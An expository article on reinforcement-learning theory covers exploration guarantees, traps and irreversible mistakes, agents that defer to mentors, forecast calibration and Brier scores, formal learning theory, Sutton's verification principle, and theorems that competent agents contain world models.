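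BayesExp, by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, explores to learn. It normally takes the action that is best according to its beliefs. When the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, it follows the plan it expects to be most informative for a while. The threshold falls over time, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties. If its prior has finite entropy, its bursts of exploration become rare enough for weak asymptotic optimality. Unlike Thompson sampling, which tries only what would be best in some environment it considers possible, BayesExp also investigates things that could never affect its reward.

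The strongest guarantee belongs to Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which is the agent that sometimes follows informative expeditions. At each step, the probability that it follows a given expedition of m steps is

the smaller of 1 / (m²(m + 1)) and η × (expected information gain)

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. If some expedition stayed informative, Inq would complete it again and again and gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible with its prior. So all expeditions must eventually become uninformative. By then the agent can accurately predict the results of any plan of a given length, including plans it isn't following. Its exploration fades away, and the action that looks best to it really is nearly the best.

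With the dogmatic prior, the agent's uncertainty about whether the punishing world is real is about 0.08 bits and doesn't shrink while the agent conforms. The probability that Inq tests whether that world is real therefore doesn't shrink either, so Inq eventually leaves the corner.

The proof requires that the agent not become more and more farsighted, since the distance it has to predict ahead might then grow faster than it can learn. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent without this restriction could be strongly asymptotically optimal. They also note that no computable agent can achieve this in every computable environment, so Inq can't run on a computer. They tested approximations in simple grid worlds with one source of reward. On a 10 by 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson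 sampling, probably because Thompson sampling often sampled a world where the reward was too far away for its planner to reach, and then moved at random.

### An agent with no model of its environment

Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all keep a probability for each possible environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, an agent that doesn't. AIQI uses its history of actions, percepts and past reward totals to predict how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of later steps if it takes each action. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it picks one at random.

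Kim and Lee's main theorem is that, for any tolerance ε above zero, the designer can choose AIQI's settings so that the gap eventually stays within ε of zero, with probability 1, in every environment of a given class. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof requires the agent to act randomly on at most one step in 1,000, predict its reward over the next 66 steps, and distinguish at least 1,000 levels of that reward. The guarantee is weaker than Inq's, because AIQI never stops exploring and its gap need not disappear. Kim and Lee describe AIQI as the first model-free agent with a proof of this kind for general environments.

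Constant exploration also deals with the opportunity that appeared only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. AIQI has the same small chance of trying this opportunity each time it appears, so over an endless life AIQI will try it infinitely often. Because its history then contains every action, Kim and Lee can use Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to show that AIQI's predictions become accurate even for actions it rarely takes.

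The theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct probabilities of its own future rewards. Those rewards depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictions, so the hypotheses must in effect include a correct account of an agent that contains the predictor. Kim and Lee satisfy this assumption with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about an ordinary program that learns to predict its rewards.

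They also prove that AIQI has a limitation when it must learn from a history that another policy produced. Hutter showed that AIXI will learn to act optimally from such a history if any policy can. AIQI may fail even then, because it learns how much reward followed each action under the other policy, which may not have used the opportunities that the action created.

### What these agents give up

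AIXI always does what is best according to its own beliefs. An agent that explores more than is best according to those beliefs must at first do worse by the same standard, sometimes far worse.

Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can choose between an option that always pays 0.95 and 100 others. One of the others always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should take the 0.95 forever, because searching would take far too long to be worth an extra 0.05. But in every environment the agent considers possible, the best policy is to pick the option that pays 1. An agent that uses Thompson sampling therefore never takes the 0.95. It tries the others one after another and needs about 50 tries on average to find the one that pays, even if it makes a new draw every turn. By its own beliefs and discounting,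 its policy is worth about 0.1 at the start, compared with 0.95 for always taking the known option.

Over the first 100 turns, the searching agent earns about 50 units less reward than an agent that knew the right option, while an agent that takes the good option earns only 5 less. After about 1,000 turns, the searching agent overtakes the one that takes the good option in total reward and stays ahead. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives almost no weight to rewards that far away.

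This sacrifice is temporary. Kim and Lee prove that if an agent's gap eventually stays within ε in every environment of a class, the agent will also come within ε of the best policy according to any prior that gives each of those environments some probability. So in the long run, it is nearly optimal by its own beliefs too. But none of these proofs for general environments establishes how long that will take, and Leike and colleagues think a definite rate is probably impossible for such large classes.

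Even an agent that overcomes its prior in this way depends on built-in knowledge. Its hypotheses have to allow for the truth, and its designer has to supply an exploration rule, such as Inq's formula or AIQI's fixed rate of random actions. AIXI wouldn't adopt such a rule by itself, because by its own beliefs the extra exploration wastes reward.

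## Exploration and irreversible mistakes

Inq and AIQI overcome bad starting beliefs by trying actions that look bad to them. Some of those actions are bad, and the agent may be unable to undo them. For example, a robot can test the ice on a frozen pond by walking onto it, but if the ice breaks, the robot will sink and be unable to use what it learned.

### Traps, ergodicity and recoverability

A trap is a situation that an agent can enter and never leave, with lasting loss of reward. An irreversible change that loses no reward is not a trap. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which can't be undone but which nobody minds. It calls an environment recoverable if the best long-run reward an agent can get is the same from every state.

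Whether a state is a trap depends on what the agent can do and whether anyone will help it. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives agents an extra action that calls a person to bring them back. A robot with that action can get out of a ditch where it would otherwise be stuck forever.

Ergodicity is a stronger condition than recoverability. In an ergodic environment, some policy will eventually take the agent from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that good results don't require full ergodicity, and that it helps if the agent can get from every state to the states where the best policy operates. Most learning theory assumes something like this, or assumes that the agent is returned to the start after each attempt, as with the diver. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object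 that most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a treasure that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a pit that gives 0 forever. The agent can't come back through either door. Staying in the corridor gives 0.4 per step. The agent can't tell from the corridor which door is which.

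| Reward per step | Treasure on the left | Treasure on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 1 | 0 |
| Open the right door | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in the corridor | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Until the agent opens a door, its history is the same in both worlds, so it must choose its actions with the same probabilities in both. Suppose that over its life it opens the left door first with probability p and the right door first with probability q. It then finds the treasure with probability p in one world and q in the other. Since p + q can't exceed 1, the agent can't be sure of finding the treasure in both. It can be sure of avoiding the pit in both only if p and q are zero, and then it never finds the treasure either. The best chance of treasure it can guarantee is one half, with an equal chance of the pit.

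Neither more time in the corridor nor a better learning rule helps the agent. It learns what is behind both doors by opening either one, but if it ends up in the pit, it can't use that information. Kosoy (2019) uses a similar pair of mirror-image environments in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* to show that no algorithm can keep its regret low in both. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

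The difficulty disappears if the wrong door is only locked. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reaches the goal in 10 steps if it picks the unlocked door and 18 if it picks the locked one, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked takes 2 steps. An agent that checks first therefore needs only 12 steps, but one that guesses still always reaches the goal.

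### Why curiosity kills the cat

Cohen and colleagues proved that agents with the strongest learning guarantee eventually run into this kind of trouble. Their theorem concerns strongly asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward approaches the best achievable from their current situation in every computable environment. Under one assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to such an agent.

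An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a certain plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, it has become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent will either destroy itself or lose the ability to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an autopilot that couldn't crash a plane would have very little control over it.

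The assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum in the true environment. The agent may often receive the maximum reward of 1, but it never reaches a point where it can expect close to 1 at nearly every step that matters to it. An agent that reached such a point, or "heaven", could safely stop exploring because nothing could be better. The real world seems to satisfy the assumption.

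The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot keeps passing the frozen pond but, after walking onto the ice three times and surviving, never does it again. A second environment is identical to the true one until the fourth walk, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after it. A computer could simulate this environment, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. As long as the robot stays off the ice, its history is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. But in the second environment it could get 1 at every step by taking one more walk, and by the No Heaven assumption it is getting less. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. So the robot must walk onto the ice a fourth time and, by the same argument, a fifth.

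A strongly asymptotically optimal agent therefore tries everything it can, infinitely often. If each walk on the ice carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the robot, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 walks and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Unless something keeps it off the ice, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it covers only opportunities that keep arising on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even when the No Heaven assumption is false. AIQI must also try everything, since it never stops acting at random. If it acts at random on one step in 1,000, and one of its four actions is always fatal, it will survive for at most 4,000 steps on average.

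This is consistent with the agents' guarantees, which count only the reward an agent can still get. Cohen and colleagues write that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". Regret measured from the start would include the reward lost to the trap. But agents designed to keep that kind of regret low in ergodic environments were already well known to fall into traps in environments that have them. The new result is that a much weaker requirement is also enough to doom an agent.

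### Is the guarantee too demanding?

The theorem is arguably a stronger objection to the guarantee than to exploration. To meet the guarantee, the robot has to allow for a world where the fourth walk on thin ice leads to paradise, then for one where the fifth does. Cohen and colleagues largely agree. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never find out, but he sensibly never tried. They also think it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee.

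Real agents also start with some knowledge of danger. But even near certainty that the ice is deadly doesn't help a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, because its guarantee covers every computable environment, however unlikely. The agent would have to rule out entirely the possibility of a paradise under the ice, and aim to succeed only in the environments that remain. Someone would have to know about thin ice beforehand to do this, so it works only for dangers that people have foreseen, and the concern is about those they haven't.

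Cohen and colleagues compare this with parenting. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. By the time the child leaves home, it should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

The theorem also doesn't specify when the disaster will come, so a robot might do twenty years of useful work first. And "incapacitated" is sometimes too strong a word, because an event can become inaccessible without any real loss of capacity, as Cohen and colleagues concede. If the owner puts a fence round the pond, for example, drowning becomes inaccessible but the robot is unharmed. Still, a capable agent in an open world will nearly always have ways to wreck itself, and nobody can block them all.

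### An agent that lets its mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an agent called Mentee. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action that looks best given its beliefs. To explore, it lets a mentor choose its actions. The mentor may be a person or an existing program that people trust. Mentee decides when to defer using a formula that closely resembles Inq's. It is more likely to defer the more information about the environment or the mentor's habits it expects to gain by letting the mentor act for a while.

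They prove that, if Mentee doesn't become more and more farsighted, its probability of deferring goes to zero and its expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor's policy would earn from the same position. As with Inq, there is eventually little left to learn. By then Mentee can predict what following the mentor would earn, and it would switch if its own plans were doing worse.

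Mentee's test environment was a 10 by 10 grid where some squares gave rewards and others were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. The other learning agents explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

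This result is encouraging, but it depended on the mentor already knowing what to avoid, even though it had no idea how to find rewards. Mentee's guarantee also covers only exploration, which it makes as safe as the mentor. Mentee could still fall into a trap while exploiting if it generalised badly from what it had seen.

Cohen and colleagues think a mentor who only watches and vetoes dangerous actions is better if the mentor can recognise danger in time. But a person may avoid a complicated and disastrous series of actions only because it would never occur to them, and might not see the danger if a machine began it.

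### Asking for help

Kosoy's agent also delegates to an advisor, and its guarantee includes losses from the beginning. She assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent knows this, and considers a finite number of possible environments. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might take that action too. In the corridor, it would wait for the advisor to open a door, and would then know that door was safe.

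If the agent cares about roughly the next H steps, its regret grows no faster than H to the power of 3/4, and its number of delegations scales as H to the power of 1/4. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, this gives a regret of at most 1,000 and about 10 delegations, ignoring constants, which increase quickly with the number of hypotheses.

Even a perfect mentor can't always keep an agent safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows. Their proof places situations along a line divided into many sections, where the right action in one section reveals nothing about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and each wrong action carries an average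 risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong about half the time, it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

They avoid this result with two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk growing at most in proportion to the distance between them. The agent follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks the mentor whenever its situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it intends. The agent makes few mistakes because it learns the policy, and each mistake is small because it asks in unfamiliar situations. Under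 these assumptions, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe over its whole life, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero as the planned length of that life grows.

The 2025 paper extends this to ordinary rewards, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Plaut and colleagues measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same start, so an agent in the pit gets no credit for doing its best there. Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

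T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions along which situations vary. Without constants and logarithms, an agent with a million steps and one dimension would ask about 32,000 times. With ten dimensions it would ask about 530,000 times, which is more than half of all steps. Self-sufficiency comes very slowly in a complicated world.

Plaut and colleagues' agent has built-in knowledge, although they write that it begins with no prior knowledge. It knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and it can measure exactly how similar two situations are. They acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray look alike, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the agent's measure of similarity would have to reflect that.

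### Caution about unknown outcomes

Optimistic agents assume they are in the best environment they can't rule out. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) plans for the worst instead. It considers the most probable environments that together make up, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy whose worst result across them is highest. In the corridor, each door has a worst case of 0, so the agent stays where it is and collects 0.4. A pessimistic agent would learn very little on its own, so this one also has a mentor, and sometimes defers when the mentor might do much better.

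Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it asks the mentor for help less and less often. They also prove a safety result that Mentee lacks. For any event in a chosen class, a designer can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the event never happens unless the mentor causes it first. The designer needn't be able to define the event, which is useful for disasters that nobody has thought of. But the theorem also covers good events, so the agent leaves unprecedented successes to its mentor too. The calculation is intractable in general, and the true environment has to be among the agent's hypotheses.

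Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that learns without a mentor. At each step, it either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be negative without limit. The policy works in one familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. The agent tries the policy only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and stops using it wherever the results are clearly bad. Mistakes within that distance can do only limited harm, so the agent can learn from them.

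For any fixed distribution of situations, the agent's average regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps grows. An agent that always tries the policy on its first step can have infinite expected regret if extreme situations are common enough. But if every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no agent can do well. As in the corridor with two doors, the policy might be excellent or ruinous, and the agent can find out only by trying it.

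Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only where it can expect to be able to return. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known for all cases, so their algorithm searches a smaller set of safe policies. In a simulation of Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods. The method depends on starting beliefs good enough to tell a slope that a rover can climb back up from one it can't.

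An agent can also learn from recordings which outcomes are permanent. In Chowdhury and colleagues' example, the direct route to a goal takes 10 steps across thin ice, but half the time the agent falls through and loses the whole 50-step episode. The direct route therefore takes ½ × 10 + ½ × 50 = 30 steps on average, while a detour takes 20. Many planners would still choose the ice because their model predicts the average of crossing and falling. That outcome never occurs, and it doesn't look like a fall. Chowdhury and colleagues' planner instead samples several possible futures and estimates how long each would take to reach the goal. No recorded agent climbs out of the water, so the estimated time from there becomes very long without anyone labelling the fall as a failure. The planner had the highest average success rate on nine simulated tasks. But some agent had to fall through the ice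 to produce the recordings, and the planner may also treat a state as permanent because no recorded agent happened to leave it.

### The missing bit

The agent in the corridor lacks exactly one bit of information, which it can't get safely from its own experience. Anyone who knows the answer can supply it, such as a mentor or whoever left the recordings, and they may know about dangers the designer never heard of. In this sense, even an agent that has to avoid traps can learn to avoid ones it had no built-in knowledge of.

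But the agent can use borrowed knowledge only if it already has some reason to trust the source. Kosoy's agent learns that a door is safe by watching the advisor open it, because it considers only hypotheses in which the advisor avoids traps. An agent that thought the advisor equally likely to be reckless would learn nothing about the door until it saw what happened next, which would be too late if the door led to the pit, because both would have fallen in. Liaw and Plaut's agent similarly relies on abstaining being safe, which is true for a robot on a factory floor but not for a surgeon halfway through an operation. The agent can't test such assumptions by trial and error without risking the mistakes they are meant to prevent, so at least some of them have to be in place before it starts.

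## What it means for learned knowledge to be correct

An agent that has explored for years without falling into a trap may have stored a lot of information, some of it false. It may also believe something true for a bad reason, and the next thing it learns the same way could easily be false.

### Stored data, belief and knowledge

Stored data is whatever an agent has recorded, whether or not the agent uses it. If no part of a thermostat's program ever reads its temperature log, the log doesn't affect what the thermostat does. A belief is information that the agent treats as true when it acts.

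Philosophers disagree about borderline cases of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes one that Colin Radford invented in 1966. In a history quiz, Albert is asked when Queen Elizabeth died and answers "1603". He thinks he is guessing, but he gets this and most of the other answers right because he once learned them and never forgot them. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some reply that he believes it without realising, and others that he doesn't know it.

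A belief can be true without being knowledge. If someone feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does, their belief was true but they didn't know the coin would land that way. The traditional analysis of knowledge therefore also requires justification.

Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, from his 1948 book *Human Knowledge*, suggests that this is still not enough. In the version in Cambridge University Press' *Knowing What Knowing Is* (2018), someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 9:12 and believes that it is 9:12, which happens to be true. They have a good reason for their belief, since clocks are usually right. Ten minutes later, they would have formed a false belief with the same justification. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had already described one in about 770, in which a traveller sees a mirage and then finds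 real water under a rock at the same spot.

Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge only if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Frank Ramsey had an early version of this idea, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A stopped twelve-hour clock shows the right time for only two minutes a day, so by this standard reading it doesn't give knowledge even when the time is right. Reliabilism also suits agents that can't justify their beliefs. The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted a theory that would allow a frog or a dog to have knowledge, and such a theory could cover a robot too.

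But reliability depends on where the agent is. In a well-known example, Henry drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. His eyesight is reliable in most places but not in this county, and most philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn. No analysis of knowledge has won general acceptance, but a designer can still choose a range of situations and measure how accurate an agent's beliefs are in them.

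### Four weather forecasters

Suppose four forecasters each give a probability of rain for each of the same ten days, and it rains on three of those days. A forecaster's accuracy is the share of days on which the outcome they thought more likely happened. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they said 30%, and likewise for every other probability they gave.

The Brier score comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual modern form, it is

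Brier score = average of (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability of rain, and o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The score is the sum of two parts. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained when the forecaster gave it. Refinement measures how mixed the weather was on days with the same forecast. If it rained on a share r of those days, they contribute r(1 − r), which is zero if they were all wet or all dry.

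| Forecaster | Forecasts | Accuracy | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% every day | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0% on five dry days, 60% on the rest | 80% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Cara | 0% on the same five days, 100% on the rest | 80% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Dan | 10% on the seven dry days, 80% on the three wet ones | 100% | 0.019 | 0 | 0.019 |

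Ana is perfectly calibrated, but she needs to know only how often it rains to achieve that. Dan can tell every wet day from every dry one, though he isn't calibrated. Ben and Cara are equally accurate, but Cara is overconfident. Brier found similar overconfidence in a series of 85 real forecasts, where it rained about half the time when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more. In practice, ten days are too few to judge anyone's calibration. Even if the chance of rain is 30% each day, a ten-day period will have exactly three wet days only 27% of the time.

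A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing even less than Ana. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that randomised strategies can achieve calibration without any knowledge of what produces the weather. Roughly, the forecaster keeps a record for each possible forecast. If it has rained too often on the 30% days and too rarely on the 40% days, the forecaster picks between 30% and 40% at random, and the errors tend to cancel out, whatever the weather. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) therefore recommends testing expertise with the Brier score. It also shows how to remove a forecaster's calibration error without losing the expertise. For example, if each of Cara's 100% forecasts were replaced with the share of her earlier 100% days that were wet, she would do about as well as Ben in the long run.

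Brier worried that forecasters would play the scoring system instead of saying what they thought. His score prevents this because it is proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score from stating their real probability. If that probability is p, the expected score for stating f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

which is lowest when f = p. Scoring the plain distance between f and o would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who thought the chance of rain was 70% would expect 0.42 from saying so and 0.30 from saying 100%.

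A good score still doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful for a particular decision. Suppose a farmer can cover the hay for 1 a day, and rain on uncovered hay costs 4. Covering is then worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 25%. Over the ten days, the farmer loses 10 by relying on Ana, 5 by relying on either Ben or Cara, and 3 by relying on Dan, so Cara's overconfidence does no harm here. But if rain costs only 1.5, covering is worthwhile only above 67%. A farmer who relies on Ben then never covers the hay and loses 4.5, while one who relies on Cara covers it five times and loses 5, which is worse than ignoring her forecasts and never covering it.

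### Reaching the truth without being able to tell

A forecaster's score covers only past forecasts. Formal learning theory judges a method by whether it is sure to reach the truth eventually, whatever the truth is. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, traces this standard to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all ravens are black. Using a bold method, the ornithologist sees one black raven, concludes that all ravens are black, and changes that answer only if a raven of another colour turns up. Using a sceptical method, the ornithologist accepts only what the observations prove, and so never reaches an answer if every raven is black. The bold method settles on the right answer whether or not all ravens are black, at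 least about the ravens that the ornithologist will ever see.

But the ornithologist may never know that the answer is final. As William James put it, "no bell tolls" when science finds the truth. If all ravens are black, the bold method was right from the first bird, but even after a million black ravens the ornithologist can't rule out that the next one will be white.

E. Mark Gold applied this standard to language learning in 1967. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner receives information about an unknown language one piece at a time and guesses the language after each piece. A class of languages is learnable if some algorithm eventually settles permanently on the correct guess for every language in the class, even if the learner doesn't know when it has done so.

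Gold found that whether a class of languages can be learned depends largely on the kind of information the learner receives. A "text" gives only examples that belong to the language, while an "informant" also identifies strings that don't. Even the regular languages, a very simple class, are not learnable from text.

Suppose a language contains either every string of a's up to some maximum length or all strings of a's. A learner that sees only "a" must eventually guess that the language contains nothing else, because that may be true. If "aa" then appears and nothing longer follows, the learner must eventually guess that the language contains just "a" and "aa". Someone could keep adding a longer string each time the learner settled on a guess. The examples would then come from the language with all strings of a's, but the learner would keep changing its guess forever. An informant prevents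 this by revealing, for example, that "aaaa" isn't in the language. An agent that can try things and see them fail also gets evidence of what is wrong.

Sticking to a belief until evidence contradicts it doesn't always work either. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of observations can contradict either hypothesis, so an agent that starts with the wrong one can dismiss every swan of the other colour as an exception. A better rule is to switch when over 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour, which eventually settles on the truth in either case.

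Eventual success is a weak guarantee, though. A method that gave absurd answers about the first million ravens and then adopted the bold rule would still meet the standard. The guarantee also covers only the possibilities the theorist has listed, such as the two about swans.

### Sutton's verification principle

Richard Sutton proposed a more practical test in a short essay, *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). He argues that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge without human help. He sums this up as "Never program anything bigger than your head", because if people have to find and correct the system's errors, it can't grow beyond what they can monitor.

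By this standard, the chess program Deep Blue was only partly successful. It checked by search whether a move led to a good position, but it couldn't assess the rules it used to score positions, which people had tuned. The backgammon program TD-Gammon could assess and improve its own scoring. Databases such as CYC were at the other extreme, storing facts that people had typed in. They might contain the statement that birds have wings, but they couldn't check it.

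In a note from the previous day, Sutton (2001) explains that connecting knowledge to sensors isn't enough. A robot may recognise doorways by sight, but if failing to get through one doesn't change how it recognises them, it will make the same mistake again. A robot that recognises chairs can improve by trying to sit on them and measuring how well that goes. Sutton calls this a recogniser of "sittable" things, which is accurate because a low wall would also pass the test. An agent that verifies its knowledge by acting learns the distinctions that affect the results of its tests, which may not be the ones people have in mind.

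Sutton's principle is too strong as a claim about creating knowledge, because people can gain knowledge from testimony without verifying it themselves. No one alive can observe that Elizabeth I died in 1603, but many people know it. *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and corrects many mistaken beliefs by reading it. The reader was lucky to win the book, but the new beliefs can still be knowledge, even if the reader never checks an entry.

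It is more convincing as a claim about maintaining knowledge. One of his examples of a database fact is that Springfield is the capital of Illinois. A machine that had learned the capital in 1830 would have stored "Vandalia", which was correct until the state government moved in 1839. Without a way to check, it would still give that answer. The check could also rely on testimony, such as asking again or comparing two sources. An agent can also test a source on the claims the agent can check, and use the results to decide how much to trust its other claims. A guidebook that was right about 50 streets is probably right about the next one, though it may be wrong about opening hours.

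Verification must also stop somewhere. To test for chairs, the robot relies on a sensor that measures whether it is sitting properly. It could test that sensor with another, but at any time it has to rely on some test that it hasn't checked. In mathematics, that test can be a computer proof checker.

### Competent agents and correct models

Sutton wanted agents to check their knowledge by testing whether it works. Two mathematical results go further and show that if an agent does well enough in enough different situations, an outsider can work out a correct model of its environment from its behaviour alone.

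The model in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) is causal, meaning it predicts what happens when someone interferes with part of the environment. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a lawn is wet. Someone turns the sprinkler off and then, with probability q, pours water over the lawn. If p is the chance that the lawn gets wet with the sprinkler off and nobody pouring, the lawn is wet with probability q + (1 − q)p. The best guess changes from "dry" to "wet" when this probability passes one half. If an agent that always makes the best guess changes its answer at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. A similar test with the sprinkler on gives the corresponding probability, and if the two probabilities differ, the sprinkler affects the lawn.

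Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. If the agent knows which interference has occurred, and its regret is at most δ for every mixture of interferences of a certain kind, then its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and if the agent has no regret, its decisions determine the model exactly.

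The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and it excludes some finely tuned environments. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change what its reward depends on, just as guessing that the lawn is wet doesn't make it wet. Richens and Everitt expected that this last assumption could be removed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that removes it.

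*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sufficiently general agent, one that acts on its environment to pursue many different goals, has a model of that environment encoded in its policy, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. By contrast, Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can use the world itself as its model.

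The assumptions are that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can't become trapped. A goal may combine up to n sub-goals in sequence and may offer alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

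Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. Someone asks a robot to press it 100 times and lets the robot choose which result to aim for, at most r openings or more than r. A perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is 29 or less and "at most r" when r is 30 or more. Its actions show its choice, so an observer can vary r, find where the choice changes, and conclude that the probability is about 0.3. A less competent agent may switch at a slightly different point, which makes the estimate less precise.

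If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's policy, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability P | Sub-goals n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.069 |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0068 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0047 |

Even an agent that fails often must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals. But the theorem guarantees little about rare events. In the last row, the possible error is almost five times the true probability, so an agent could meet the standard without encoding the difference between a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling through the ice and no chance at all.

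The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its policy may contain no information about the size of any probability. To reach a state on the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead there. With two actions, it would choose the same one whether their chances of leading there were 60% and 40% or 99% and 1%.

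Real agents are also much better at some goals than others. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about their models, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent reliably achieves the goals that involve a particular transition between states, its model of that transition must be accurate, even if the agent fails at other goals. Another extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), covers agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state.

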